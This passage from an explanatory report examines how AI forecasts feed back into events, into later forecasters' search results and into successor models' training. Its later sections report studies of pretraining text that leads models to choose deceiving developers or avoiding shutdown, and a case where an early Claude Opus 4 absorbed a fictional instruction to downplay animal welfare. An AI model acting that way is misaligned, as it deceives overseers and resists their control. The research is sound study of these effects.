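The experiments in France and Denmark were saturation designs, which vary the treated share between clusters. Researchers can use them to estimate T(s) and C(s) at several values of s and see who loses as the share grows. These designs also require separate markets and large differences in the share of competitors treated. If no market is fully treated, researchers have to extrapolate to estimate T(1). In Denmark the highest local share was 91%, so the extrapolation was short. It would be much longer for a test that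 gave a forecast to 5% of a chatbot's users.

### Switching a market on and off

When there is only one market, researchers can run a switchback experiment, in which they treat everyone in the market during some periods and nobody during others. Ride-hailing companies often use this design because drivers under a new pricing rule would compete with drivers under the old one if both rules applied at once.

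*Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (Liu and Zhong, 2026) gives the example of a company that sets its fare at random to $2.00 or $2.20 a mile for each block of 1,000 ride requests. After 20,000 requests, the company has only 20 independent assignments to compare. For the comparison to be valid, Liu and Zhong assume that people don't change their behaviour in anticipation of a later period, as riders would if they knew the fare was about to fall, and that the effects of earlier periods disappear after a known time.

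The second assumption fails if a price takes time to recover. Suppose the forecast in the share example is available to everyone on some days and to nobody on others. The price is $102 on days with the forecast, but it falls back slowly toward $100 and averages $101 on days without it. The experiment gives an effect of $1 instead of $2.

Researchers can reduce this bias by discarding data from just after each switch or by using longer periods. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) reports that the effects of a temporary fare increase usually fade within one or two hours, so a few weeks contain many usable periods. *Trustworthy Online Marketplace Experimentation with Budget-split Design* (2020) warns that the experiment can last for months if an effect takes a week to appear.

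Running the standard design for longer reduces its error only slowly. In the model used by *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022), the error shrinks no faster than the cube root of the experiment's length grows, so halving it takes at least eight times as long. Discarding the data from just after each switch helped considerably in simulations, but only because the effects in that model eventually fade.

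### Calculating the missing effect from prices

An ordinary test on individuals can be enough if people affect each other only through prices. Comparing treated and untreated people then gives the direct effect of the treatment at the current price, and Munro and colleagues show how to estimate the indirect effect through price changes.

In the share example, suppose traders with the forecast want to buy 0.2 more shares each than traders without it. Both groups face the same price, so the test can measure this difference but not the forecast's effect on the price. Suppose also that a $1 increase in the price reduces net demand (the shares people want to buy minus those they want to sell) by 0.1 shares per trader. If everyone had the forecast, the price would have to rise by 0.2 ÷ 0.1 = $2 to balance demand and supply again.

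Munro and colleagues propose adding small random fees or discounts to each person's trades to learn how demand responds to prices. The method needs a large market where prices balance supply and demand, and where each person's outcome depends only on those prices and on whether that person was treated. It would miss the influence of a trader who repeated the forecast to a friend. The calculation is also only approximate for large changes, because demand may not respond linearly.

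In a marketplace, researchers can also randomise whichever side is scarcer. In *One-Sided Randomization in Two-Sided Platform Experiments*, Johari and Murthy (2026) proved that this removes most of the bias in a model where customers book listings in order of arrival and one side greatly outnumbers the other. The job example partly shows why. If the researcher publicises half of the 50 vacancies instead of informing some of the job seekers, employers fill every vacancy in both groups, and the test correctly finds no effect on total hiring.

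Researchers can also randomise both sides of a market. Chawla and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Double Diagonal Estimator*, propose a new way to analyse such experiments. In their simplified model, the new method underestimates the true effect and the standard method overestimates it, so the two estimates together would give a range for the effect.

### Why a general AI model is harder to test

A job board can leave a town out of an experiment, but a general AI model has users all over the world who trade the same shares and buy the same oil. If its developer withheld price forecasts in Canada, Canadians would still pay prices that users elsewhere had moved. Comparing Canada with other countries would miss this shared effect, as in the share example. Experiments on clusters of users are more realistic for local outcomes, such as queues at a clinic or traffic on a bridge.

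Users can also ask another company's model. Different models tend to give similar forecasts, so a test in which one company withholds its answers may find almost no effect even if AI forecasts as a whole have a large one. To remove that influence, all the major providers would have to act together and stop users from finding the same forecasts in the news.

Bans and outages come closest to switching off a model for everyone, but they remove all its uses at once. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports that after Italy banned ChatGPT in March 2023, the shares of Italian companies more exposed to the technology fell by about 9% relative to those less exposed. This is evidence that investors thought the technology valuable, but we can learn very little from it about forecasts. The 9% is also a difference between two groups of companies, so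 it overstates the total loss if investors moved money from the more exposed companies to the less exposed ones.

A developer could instead randomise by question. It might take 1,000 unrelated local events, such as whether a concert will sell out, and give forecasts to everyone who asks about 500 of them and to nobody who asks about the others. This would capture how users affect each other within each event, if the events do not affect one another and people cannot easily get the forecasts elsewhere.

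Even then, the estimate would be rough. If each event has about a 50% chance of happening, the difference between the two groups would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the developer could reliably detect only quite large effects. The effects of self-fulfilling and self-negating forecasts could also cancel out in the average. And the method does not work for the events that matter most, such as a presidential election or a financial crisis, because there are too few of them and they affect almost everything else.

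A switchback experiment has another problem when the model produces text, because the text can keep influencing people and AI systems after the developer switches the forecasts off. A fare increase has little effect once the drivers have gone home, but users copy forecasts into articles, reports and social media posts that stay online. People can read these in the next control period, and AI systems can find them in a search or train on them. Discarding a few hours or weeks of data after each switch would not remove this influence, and nobody knows how long the developer would have to wait.

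## What happens when AI forecasters retrieve earlier AI forecasts as evidence?

Most specialised AI forecasters search the web before they answer, so they may find earlier AI forecasts in published text and use them as evidence. This is a citation loop. The later forecaster may then count the same information several times and become overconfident, even if forecasts don't affect the event.

Forecasters cannot solve the problem by giving up search, because a model's training data end before the latest news. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) tested their system on 64 prediction-market questions before anyone knew the answers. Its Brier score was 0.10 with search. Without search it was 0.36, which is worse than always answering 50%. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) found that search improved the accuracy of all eight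 models tested.

### How an earlier forecast gets in

Suppose someone asks an AI forecaster whether a city's new tram line will open by the end of June. A typical system works in five steps, and an earlier AI forecast can enter or gain influence at each one:

| Step | What the system does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Turns the question into web searches | A search that includes the word "forecast" brings up other forecasts |
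| Search | Retrieves news, reports, forum posts and market prices | Some of these repeat a chatbot's estimate or reflect trades based on one |
| Filter | Keeps the most relevant pages | A page that gives odds on this exact question looks highly relevant |
| Summarise | Condenses the pages into notes | "A chatbot gives the line a 50% chance" becomes "observers see even odds" |
| Forecast | Weighs the notes and gives a probability | Three notes with one origin count as three pieces of evidence |

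*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a system that can take up to ten such steps, updating a probability and a list of evidence for and against as it goes. In Alur and colleagues' system, several agents research the question separately, and another model then looks up facts on which they disagree. That check would not catch an old forecast that all the agents had found and accepted, because they would not disagree about it.

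Existing systems read material that could contain earlier forecasts. Wang and colleagues blocked prediction-market pages in their tests but allowed forecasts that appeared in articles, because a person researching the question at the time could have read them. The agent in *Hindcast* (2026) reads posts, the comments below them and their authors' earlier posts. *Foresight Arena* (2026) gives its agents the current market price, the past week's prices and a web search.

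Market prices may be the most important route by which earlier AI forecasts reach later ones. Murphy gives the model the current price at the start, which substantially improved its forecasts on market questions. The three leading rival systems in the comparison also used the crowd's estimate. If AI systems trade in these markets, the price reflects their forecasts, just as bond prices can reflect investors' guesses about the central bank that studies those prices.

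### Counting the same evidence several times

Suppose a quarter of comparable tram lines open on time, so a forecaster starts at 25%. It then learns that the operator has begun training drivers. If operators whose lines open on time are three times as likely to have begun training by this point as operators whose lines don't, the news has a likelihood ratio of 3. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by this ratio, so odds of 1 to 3 become 1 to 1 and the forecast rises to 50%.

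A local newspaper, a consultancy and a forum user then each publish an article repeating the 50% forecast. A second forecaster also starts at 25%, reads about the drivers and finds the three articles. An independent analyst who had moved from 25% to 50% would have needed evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. If the second forecaster assumes that there is such an analyst behind each article, it multiplies the odds by 3 three more times:

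| Evidence counted so far | Odds that the line opens on time | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Record of comparable lines | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| News about the drivers | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| First article | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Second article | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| Third article | 27 to 1 | 96% |

The second forecaster has no information that the first lacked, so its answer should still be 50%. If that is the true probability, forecasting 96% gives an expected Brier score of 0.47 instead of 0.25. The error grows if the loop continues. If another article reports the 96% and a third forecaster treats that figure as independent of the news about the drivers, the third forecast rises to almost 99%.

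Copies of an earlier AI forecast do less damage if a forecaster averages the estimates it finds. Three articles that repeat a 50% forecast can't push the average above 50%, but they can outweigh other estimates. If an engineer who has inspected the track puts the chance at 20%, averaging this with one copy of the AI forecast gives 35%, and averaging it with three copies gives 42.5%.

Language models probably follow neither rule exactly. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) reports that even agents that gather a lot of evidence often fall back on "narrative aggregation", in effect combining what they read into a story. *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) found that one on-topic article often moved a small model's forecast, and that the publisher's name made no difference. Larger models may be more discerning, but a model that treats a newspaper and an unknown blog alike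 may also fail to notice that one has copied the other.

### When models read their own writing

The most direct experiments on this kind of loop used ordinary questions. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) had a model answer each question ten times, using web pages that ChatGPT or Google had cited. In most simulations, they then had the model expand one answer into an online article, added the article to its sources, and repeated the process for up to 30 rounds.

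Of 1,528 simulations with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, 79.6% ended with ten nearly identical answers. Answers to questions that called for a list counted as nearly identical if all ten named the same items. Answers to other questions counted if another model judged every pair it checked to be paraphrases. Earlier research had found a similar loss of variety in models trained on their own output.

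One question was about the best current streamers on Twitch, a live video site. At first, GPT-5.2 named some streamers in all ten answers and others in only two. After five rounds, each streamer appeared in either all ten answers or none. When Druck and Smith ran the simulation nine times, different streamers remained each time, so the final answers depended partly on which earlier answers happened to become articles.

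One article was often enough to start the process. In a set of 101 list questions, about 3% initially had matching answers. That share rose to 23% when the model's own article replaced a single source, and to 29% when its articles replaced all the sources.

The models also relied heavily on their own articles. In one set of simulations, they cited self-written sources 38.9% of the time, compared with 9.4% for other AI-written pages and 7.4% for human-written ones. The self-written articles answered the question more directly, but this explains only part of the gap. Among sources with the highest scores for directness, organisation and relevance, the models still cited self-written articles 38% of the time, compared with 13% for the others.

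Druck and Smith work at Graphite Growth, a marketing firm, and most of their questions are comparisons of products, businesses or people, which interest marketers. None of the results are about forecasts. The simulations also added no new human writing, whereas a real forecaster would keep receiving news about the tram line. A forecast also eventually turns out right or wrong, unlike an answer about who the best streamer is.

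The experiments show that a model's answers can converge without new information, but not that its forecasts would become more extreme. Convergence alone would still hurt systems that average several attempts. In one test by Alur and colleagues, averaging ten forecasts improved the Brier score from 0.118 to 0.114. That gain would disappear if all ten repeated the same number from one article.

### Why searches return AI-written pages

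Chatbots already cite many AI-written pages. In June 2026, detection software classified 42.7% of the pages that ChatGPT cited for Druck and Smith's questions as wholly or partly AI-written, up from 38.9% in January. Nobody knows how many of these pages ChatGPT wrote.

Search systems may give AI-written pages extra prominence. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) collected ten web pages for each of 1,000 questions with known answers. They had a model combine these pages into new articles and added up to 20 articles per question to the pages being searched. When two-thirds of the available pages were AI-written, about 80% of the top ten search results were too. The accuracy of the final answers stayed at about 70%.

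The AI-written pages' higher ranking was partly justified, because another model judged 67% of them correct, compared with 52% of the originals. But the stable accuracy is less reassuring for forecasting, because the new articles drew on the same ten pages and so added little or no independent evidence. This overlap does little harm when a page already contains the answer, but it would mislead a forecaster that treats agreement between pages as evidence.

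Filtering for quality would not solve the problem, because a copy can be accurate and well written. When Yu and colleagues used a language model to rank results, well-written derivative pages dominated the results. When they added deliberately misleading pages instead, the same ranking method kept almost all of them out of the top ten.

Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for why some search models prefer AI-written text in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*. They tested 13 search models on 14 collections that paired human-written passages with AI-written versions of similar meaning. The five models trained mainly on examples that people had labelled as relevant to a query favoured AI text in almost every collection. The other eight had mixed preferences. When the researchers gave three of those eight the same kind of training,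 all three shifted towards AI text.

The passages labelled relevant tended to be more fluent than the rest and to use slightly more specific words, so the search models seem to have learned to treat these qualities as signs of relevance. AI text has the same qualities. Huang and colleagues consider this a plausible contributor to the models' preference for AI text, but not the only cause, and the two qualities correlated only very weakly with the models' scores.

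One remedy was to choose the training examples differently, which removed most of the bias but made searches less accurate. The other was to remove the part of each passage's numerical representation that distinguishes AI text from human text. This left 10% to 67% of the bias on five main collections, depending on the model.

### Is this already happening to forecasts?

There seems to be no documented case of an AI forecaster citing an earlier AI forecast as evidence, but such cases may not be rare. Writers do not always mention that they asked a chatbot, and a forecaster's list of sources shows which pages it read, not where those pages got their figures.

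The closest documented problem involves human forecasts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can find human forecasts through search and copy them, which makes any claim that it matches human forecasters circular. One example in the paper is a market on whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, where people had been betting and explaining their reasoning since May 2023. Models could find and copy AI forecasts in the same way if AI systems bet or comment on such sites.

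Wang and colleagues also examined how AI agents researched their questions and found three recurring errors, one of which was following a public consensus that proved wrong. That consensus did not necessarily come from AI, but agents that make this mistake would probably also follow a consensus that AI had helped create.

Researchers could test for double counting by giving a forecaster the same news about the tram line each time, along with one, two or three articles that repeat a single AI forecast. In some runs, they would tell the forecaster that the articles share an origin. A forecaster that reasons correctly would give the same probability however many copies it read, at least when it knows they are copies.

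### Recording where forecasts come from

One remedy is to publish every forecast with a record of the model, the date and the main evidence. A later forecaster could then see that the newspaper, the consultancy and the forum user all took their 50% from the same source. Yu and colleagues suggest that search engines should map where pages get their information, and flag fluent pages that cite few sources before indexing them.

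These records would have gaps. Someone might ask a chatbot about the tram line and then put its answer into a column in their own words. As Druck and Smith note, software that detects AI writing would not catch this. A record also helps only if the forecaster uses it. The publisher's name made no difference to the small models that Lu and Zhang tested, so developers may have to build the rule into the program that runs the model instead of relying on the model's judgement.

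A cruder approach would discard every page that a detector flags as AI-written. This would remove more than 40% of the pages that ChatGPT cited for Druck and Smith's questions in June, including any with original reporting. It would also miss AI text that people had edited enough to avoid detection.

### Counting sources by origin

If the records are good enough, a forecaster can treat all the articles that repeat one forecast as a single source. In the tram example, the second forecaster already has the information about the drivers, so the three articles add nothing and its forecast stays at 50%.

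An article can repeat an old forecast and also report something new. Suppose the newspaper also interviewed a safety inspector, whose comments have a likelihood ratio of 2. The correct forecast is then 67%, but a forecaster that discards the article as a copy stays at 50%. It would do better to split each article into claims and trace each one to its source, though this takes more work and creates more opportunities for mistakes.

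Removing near-identical search results takes less work, but Druck and Smith warn that sources sometimes agree because there is a real consensus, which can be hard to distinguish from copying. Developers can also give each of several agents different evidence. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* cites a study in which this avoided herding. However, each agent then has less evidence, and different pages can still repeat the same forecast.

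### Excluding forecasts from the evidence

A forecaster that ignores all other forecasts cannot count them twice, but it loses useful information. Alur and colleagues measured part of this loss by blocking the largest prediction-market sites. On 76 market questions, their system scored 0.085 without the market price and 0.075 with it (lower is better). On a harder set of questions from 322 busier markets, the system alone scored 0.126 and the market price alone scored 0.111. A weighted average of the two scored 0.106, better than either.

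Blocking market sites doesn't fully keep their odds out of search results, because news articles often quote them. Limiting searches to a list of trusted sources may not exclude AI forecasts either, because a reputable newspaper can repeat a chatbot's forecast. The trusted sources may also be slower to report new developments.

A forecaster can keep much of the benefit by making its own estimate first and then combining it with the market price once, as Alur and colleagues did in their weighted average. It should publish both the estimate and the combined forecast. If the estimate is 30% and the market price is 60%, their average is 45%. A reader who sees only the 45% and averages it with the market price again gets 52.5%, which gives the price three-quarters of the weight instead of half. Even the first estimate may not be fully independent, because the model could have learned earlier forecasts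 during training, and restricting its searches would not remove them.

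## How do a model's forecasts shape the models trained after it?

An AI model can repeat an old forecast without searching for it, because its training data may have contained the forecast. Suppose a company's model forecasts which music festivals will sell out, and the company trains a new version every year. The old forecasts can influence a successor model by three routes:

- Fans and newspapers post the forecasts online, and the company collects those pages as training text.
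- Some festivals sell out because of the forecasts, and the new version learns from the record of which ones sold out.
- The company has the old version write thousands of answers and trains the new one to imitate them.

Developers already use training methods that make the last two routes possible. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trains language models to forecast world events by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of giving the model examples to copy. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, which describes the model's training and tests, lists "synthetic data generated by other models" among the training data.

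### Retraining on outcomes that forecasts have changed

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyses a developer who repeatedly trains a model on data produced while the previous model was in use. In the simplest case, the average outcome has a part s that does not depend on the model, which Hardt calls the stable signal, and a part proportional to the deployed forecast. A model that minimises squared error on these data will forecast their average, so:

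next forecast = s + β × last forecast

The feedback coefficient β is the share of a change in the deployed forecast that reappears in the data for the next model.

Suppose the festivals have the same reaction function as the earlier street festival, g(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, so that s = 0.2 and β = 0.5, and that 20% of festivals sold out before anyone published forecasts. A first model trained on that record gives every festival a probability of 0.2. Ticket buyers react to the forecasts, 30% of festivals sell out, and the second model, trained on those results, forecasts 0.3.

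| Model | Forecast | Share of festivals that sell out | Gap | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.22 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Third | 0.35 | 0.375 | 0.025 | 0.235 |
| Fourth | 0.375 | 0.3875 | 0.0125 | 0.2375 |
| Eventually | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.24 |

The gap halves with each new model, so each one looks more accurate than the last. This happens because the forecasts are catching up with the changes they cause, though a developer might credit better training. The Brier score gets slightly worse because sell-outs become more common, but on any one year's data, the new model would still have scored better than the old one.

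The forecasts stop changing when the next one equals the last, which gives:

final forecast = s / (1 − β)

The factor 1/(1 − β) is a multiplier, equal to 2 here. If a new ticket app permanently raises s from 0.2 to 0.25, the final forecast and the share of festivals that sell out both rise from 0.4 to 0.5.

The multiplier also applies to persistent faults in training. If a single model forecasts 10 percentage points too high, the effect on its successors is 5 points, then 2.5, and soon almost nothing. But if every new model adds 10 points to what its data show, the forecasts settle at 0.6 and half of all festivals sell out. The forecasts are 20 points higher than they would have been without the fault, but anyone who compares them with the outcomes will find an error of only 10 points.

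Strong feedback also makes old errors last longer:

| Feedback coefficient β | Multiplier | Retrainings until less than a tenth of a single error remains |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 22 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 230 |

A negative β describes self-negating forecasts. The multiplier is then below 1 because people's reactions offset part of any change.

The same equation can include the other two routes. Suppose the new model learns 20% from records of what happened and 80% from copies of the old forecasts. The next forecast is then 0.2 × (0.2 + 0.5p) + 0.8p, or 0.04 + 0.9p. The feedback coefficient rises from 0.5 to 0.9, but the part that doesn't depend on the model shrinks from 0.2 to 0.04, so the final forecast is still 0.4. With copying, removing most of an error takes 22 retrainings instead of 4. If the new model learns only from copies, β = 1 and s = 0, so it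 repeats the old forecast whether or not it was right.

Each model also learns from a limited number of events, which adds random error, and part of that error carries over to the next model. If every round adds an independent error of the same typical size, the accumulated error eventually reaches 1/√(1 − β²) times the error from a single round, or about 2.3 times for β = 0.9. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, show how to account for these inherited errors. In their tests, ordinary margins of error, which include only the latest round's error, could miss the stable value far more often than they should. One test used a language-model system whose router chose which responses to sample, and therefore which examples it would later learn from.

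### When feedback is very strong

If β = 1 and s is positive, each new forecast is higher than the last by s, so there is no stable value. If β is greater than 1, the increases get larger each time. A probability cannot rise above 1, so a real reaction function must eventually flatten out. Predictions that are not probabilities can rise further.

Hardt's main example is a platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and displays those with the highest predictions most prominently. Suppose two videos have stable signals of 6 and 3 minutes, and each predicted minute adds 2 minutes of watching (β = 2). If the platform starts by predicting zero for both, its next predictions are 6, 18 and 42 minutes for the first video and 3, 9 and 21 for the second. The first video's watch time would match its prediction only if the prediction were minus 6 minutes.

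Hardt proves that a suitable penalty on large predictions, a form of regularisation, stops this growth. With a penalty of strength δ, the rule becomes:

next prediction = (s + β × last prediction) / (1 + δ)

The predictions now converge as long as β is between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. With δ = 4, they settle at 2 minutes for the first video and 1 minute for the second. The first prediction is still twice the second, so retraining has recovered the direction of the stable signal (the relative sizes of its parts). But both predictions are too low, because people watch the videos for 10 and 5 minutes.

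This is enough for a platform that only ranks videos, but a forecaster has to publish a number. With a penalty of δ = 0.5, the festival forecasts would settle at 0.2 while 30% of festivals sold out. If the developer knows β and it is not 1, they can calculate the self-consistent forecast from the penalised one.

The ranking is also less reliable if people react more strongly to some forecasts than to others. Suppose one festival has s = 0.2 and β = 0.5, while another has s = 0.3 and β = 0. Ordinary retraining leads to forecasts of 0.4 and 0.3, so the festival with the weaker stable signal ranks first. Hardt allows for such differences and notes that stable predictions may then not be proportional to the stable signal.

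### A stable forecast can still do harm

Convergence only means that the forecast matches the world it has helped to create. The final festival forecast of 0.4 is twice the share that sold out before anyone published forecasts. The latest data would not show this increase, because 40% of festivals now sell out. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such stable points to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

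More sold-out festivals may be welcome, but the same arithmetic applies to events that nobody wants. Suppose lenders read a model's forecasts of which small shops will close, and refuse loans to those at high risk. If a shop's probability of closing is 0.1 + 0.6p, where p is the forecast probability, the forecasts of successive models converge to 0.25. The final forecast is correct, but of the 25 shops in every 100 that close, 15 close because of the forecasts.

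The end point can also depend on the first model's forecast. With the S-shaped reaction function described earlier, successors' forecasts drift to about 0.15 if the first forecast was below 0.5, and to about 0.85 if it was above. A small error in the first model could therefore have a large effect on the final outcome, long after the company has withdrawn that model.

### Does training on AI-written text ruin later models?

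Most research on the text route has studied general quality rather than forecasts. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) described "model collapse", in which models trained on earlier models' output first lose rare cases and may eventually produce little variety.

Rare cases can be lost by chance alone. Suppose a model correctly gives a type of flood a probability of 1 in 2,000 and generates 1,000 examples for its successor. There is a 61% chance that none of them contains the flood. If none does, a successor trained only on those examples would learn that such floods never happen and never generate one for the next model. This matters for forecasters because people often consult them about rare disasters.

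Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate a new dataset of the same size, and trained the next model on that dataset. Later models predicted real text less accurately and sometimes wrote things the original model would never have written. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original text in each round, the damage was minor.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) questioned the assumption that generated text replaces real text. They trained sequences of small models on short children's stories. Models got worse when newly generated stories replaced the previous dataset, but not when the researchers kept the original stories and added the generated ones. Dataset size did not explain the difference, because models also got worse on equally large datasets of only generated stories.

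Keeping the original data worked less well for an image model trained on faces. Its errors still grew, though slowly, and it seemed to stop generating details such as glasses. Rare features can disappear even when most of a model's output looks fine.

Part of the dispute was over the definition of model collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. When an image model's error doubled by the fifth round and then stopped growing, one group of researchers called this collapse because the error had increased, while another said the model had avoided collapse because the error had levelled off. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most catastrophic predictions unrealistically assume that developers delete all their old data after each round. They take the loss of rare cases more seriously.

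The dispute has narrowed since then, but researchers still disagree about how much real data is enough. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a mathematical result in which collapse persists even when developers mix real and generated data, and suggests they may need fresh real data in every round. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) also emphasises research showing that the share of real data must stay high enough.

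By contrast, *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) proves for a simple statistical model that any fixed share of real data above zero prevents collapse, even if the developer cannot tell which data are real. The share can also shrink towards zero, provided it shrinks slowly enough. But the model approaches the truth more slowly when the share is smaller.

In Hardt's calculations for language models, that speed depends on whether the developer keeps old training data. If each training set contains 10% fresh real text and 90% text from the latest model, an initial error shrinks by 10% per round and halves in about seven rounds. If the developer instead adds new text in those proportions to everything collected before, halving the error eventually takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed. Keeping all old data protects a good original dataset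 but also preserves the errors of a bad one. The calculations assume unlimited data, so they don't account for rare cases being lost by chance.

The number of models may matter too. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided a fixed amount of text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 small models. In each of ten rounds, they pooled the models' outputs, shuffled them and divided them again as training data for the next round. The single model was best at first, because it had the most data, but then got worse quickly. Over all ten rounds, the group of four had the best average performance.

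Variety still helped when a tenth of the training data in each round was fresh Wikipedia text, and it helped more when the researchers used larger models and datasets. Even the larger models were tiny by current standards. The experiment also measured how well models predicted ordinary text, so it does not show that several forecasters would correct each other's forecasts.

### Can text about AI make later models behave as it describes?

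Stories, articles and research papers about AI systems often describe them deceiving people or resisting shutdown. A model trained on this text and then told it is an AI may behave the same way, which would make the text a self-fulfilling prediction. Tice, Radmard and colleagues describe their paper *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) as the first controlled study of this idea.

Researchers trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, changing only the text about AI during pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from general text. Two versions received extra AI-written documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations for one version and badly for the other. For a third, the researchers removed most text about AI. They then gave each version situations with two possible actions and counted how often it chose the "misaligned"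 one, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices on topics covered by the extra documents | Misaligned choices on other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |

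Ordinary text about AI seems to make models behave worse, since removing it reduced misaligned choices by 14 to 18 percentage points. But the extra negative documents had only a small effect, and none on topics they did not cover, while the positive documents had a much larger effect.

The benefit of the positive documents survived later training to answer users safely and helpfully. When the researchers also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on positive documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on negative documents also did better than the ordinary one after this later training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct later.

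These results show that predictions in training text can influence a model, but they probably overstate what a few published forecasts would do. For each side of each covered question, the researchers generated nearly 3,000 documents that explained why the AI had rejected the alternative. They trained each version only once, because pretraining is expensive, and their questions had only two possible answers. A model's choice in a short written scenario may differ from what it would do with real tools.

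How long a forecast influences a model may depend on when in training the model learns it. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which uses similar documents to teach values, cites research in which further training quickly erased behaviour learned in late training but had much less effect on behaviour learned in pretraining. If forecasts work the same way, a developer could find it hard to remove one that a model learned early.

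### Have successors inherited specific forecasts?

The closest documented case involves fictional instructions, not forecasts. In one experiment, Anthropic told an earlier Claude model that a chicken company called Jones Foods was involved in its training and wanted it to dismiss concerns about animal welfare. The researchers published the model's responses, and about 150,000 of these transcripts ended up in the pretraining data for Claude Opus 4 without the instructions that explained the fictional setting.

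An early version of Claude Opus 4 then sometimes treated the story as real. In its system card, Anthropic gives an example in which the user asks how the model is, and the model reminds itself to put Jones Foods' interests first. This happened mostly when the prompt used the same unusual format as the transcripts or mentioned animal welfare. Anthropic thinks the format and the large number of transcripts both contributed. Small follow-up experiments suggested that the transcripts had not changed the model's behaviour more broadly.

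Forecasts could lose their context in a similar way. Suppose a website publishes thousands of AI forecasts that assume a new transport subsidy, but states this assumption only on its home page. A successor might learn the probabilities without learning that they depended on the subsidy.

Human forecasts are another partial comparison. Paleka and colleagues warn that prices and forecasts from prediction-market websites can easily enter a model's training data, and the model could learn to copy them. Two models whose training data end on the same date may have seen different numbers of these forecasts, so one could score better on old questions without being better at forecasting.

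There seems to be no published test of whether a model has inherited an earlier AI's forecasts of particular events. A developer could test for this by publishing its current model's forecasts for a random half of 1,000 events that will still be undecided when it trains its next model. It would then ask the new model to forecast all 1,000 without letting it search. The two models would probably agree on many events anyway, but closer agreement on the published half would be evidence that the new model had inherited forecasts.

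Such forecasts would be a tiny part of all training text. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives a total of more than 10 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. But in Hardt's calculation, a language model learns separately what to write in each context, so a forecast's influence depends on how much of the text about the event repeats it. An AI forecast of a presidential election would appear alongside millions of human-written pages, while a forecast of whether a village festival will sell out might be the source of most of what people have written on that question.

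### Can developers filter out earlier forecasts?

Developers publish little about how they handle AI-written text. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic lists "deduplication and classification" among its methods for filtering data but doesn't say whether it tries to remove other models' writing. Thinking Machines Lab published even less about its Inkling model, which it trained on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. Willison, in *Inkling*, found "almost nothing of interest" in the lab's documentation of the data.

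There is a lot of AI-generated text to filter out. A 2026 study by Dolezal and colleagues, cited by Pew Research Center, put the AI-generated share of new web material at 35%. Paying people for new data may not avoid the problem, because AI-written answers have also appeared in data from crowd workers, according to *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026).

Removing duplicate pages would reduce the number of exact copies of a forecast, but not the number of articles that reword it. After the Jones Foods problem, Anthropic began adding canary strings to the transcripts it publishes. These are distinctive sequences of characters that let developers find a document and exclude it from training. They would work for a company's own archive of forecasts, but a journalist who quotes one is unlikely to copy the string.

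Anthropic corrected Claude Opus 4 by training it on prompts from the original experiment, paired with responses based on the behaviour of Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model that the transcripts had not influenced. This removed most of the problem. Developers could try the same with inherited forecasts if they still had a model from before the forecasts spread. But that model would know nothing about recent events, and the correction would itself make the new model imitate an old one.

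Even if a developer removes every AI-written page from the training data, the data will still reflect the effects of forecasts on events. If the festival forecasts raise the share of sell-outs from 20% to 40%, reporters will write accurate articles about the extra sold-out festivals, and the next model will learn from those articles.

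## Does wide use give a predictor more reason to steer events?

A model can change events even if nothing in its training rewards it for doing so. The festival model's successors raised the share of sell-outs from 20% to 40% just by learning from records of what had happened. Developers face a different problem if training favours some forecasts because of their effects.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) say that a learner has an incentive to do something if doing it would improve its score. They call the incentive hidden if the training method would not produce the behaviour even with unlimited training. Changing the method can reveal a hidden incentive even if the scoring stays the same.

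### How the incentive grows with the audience

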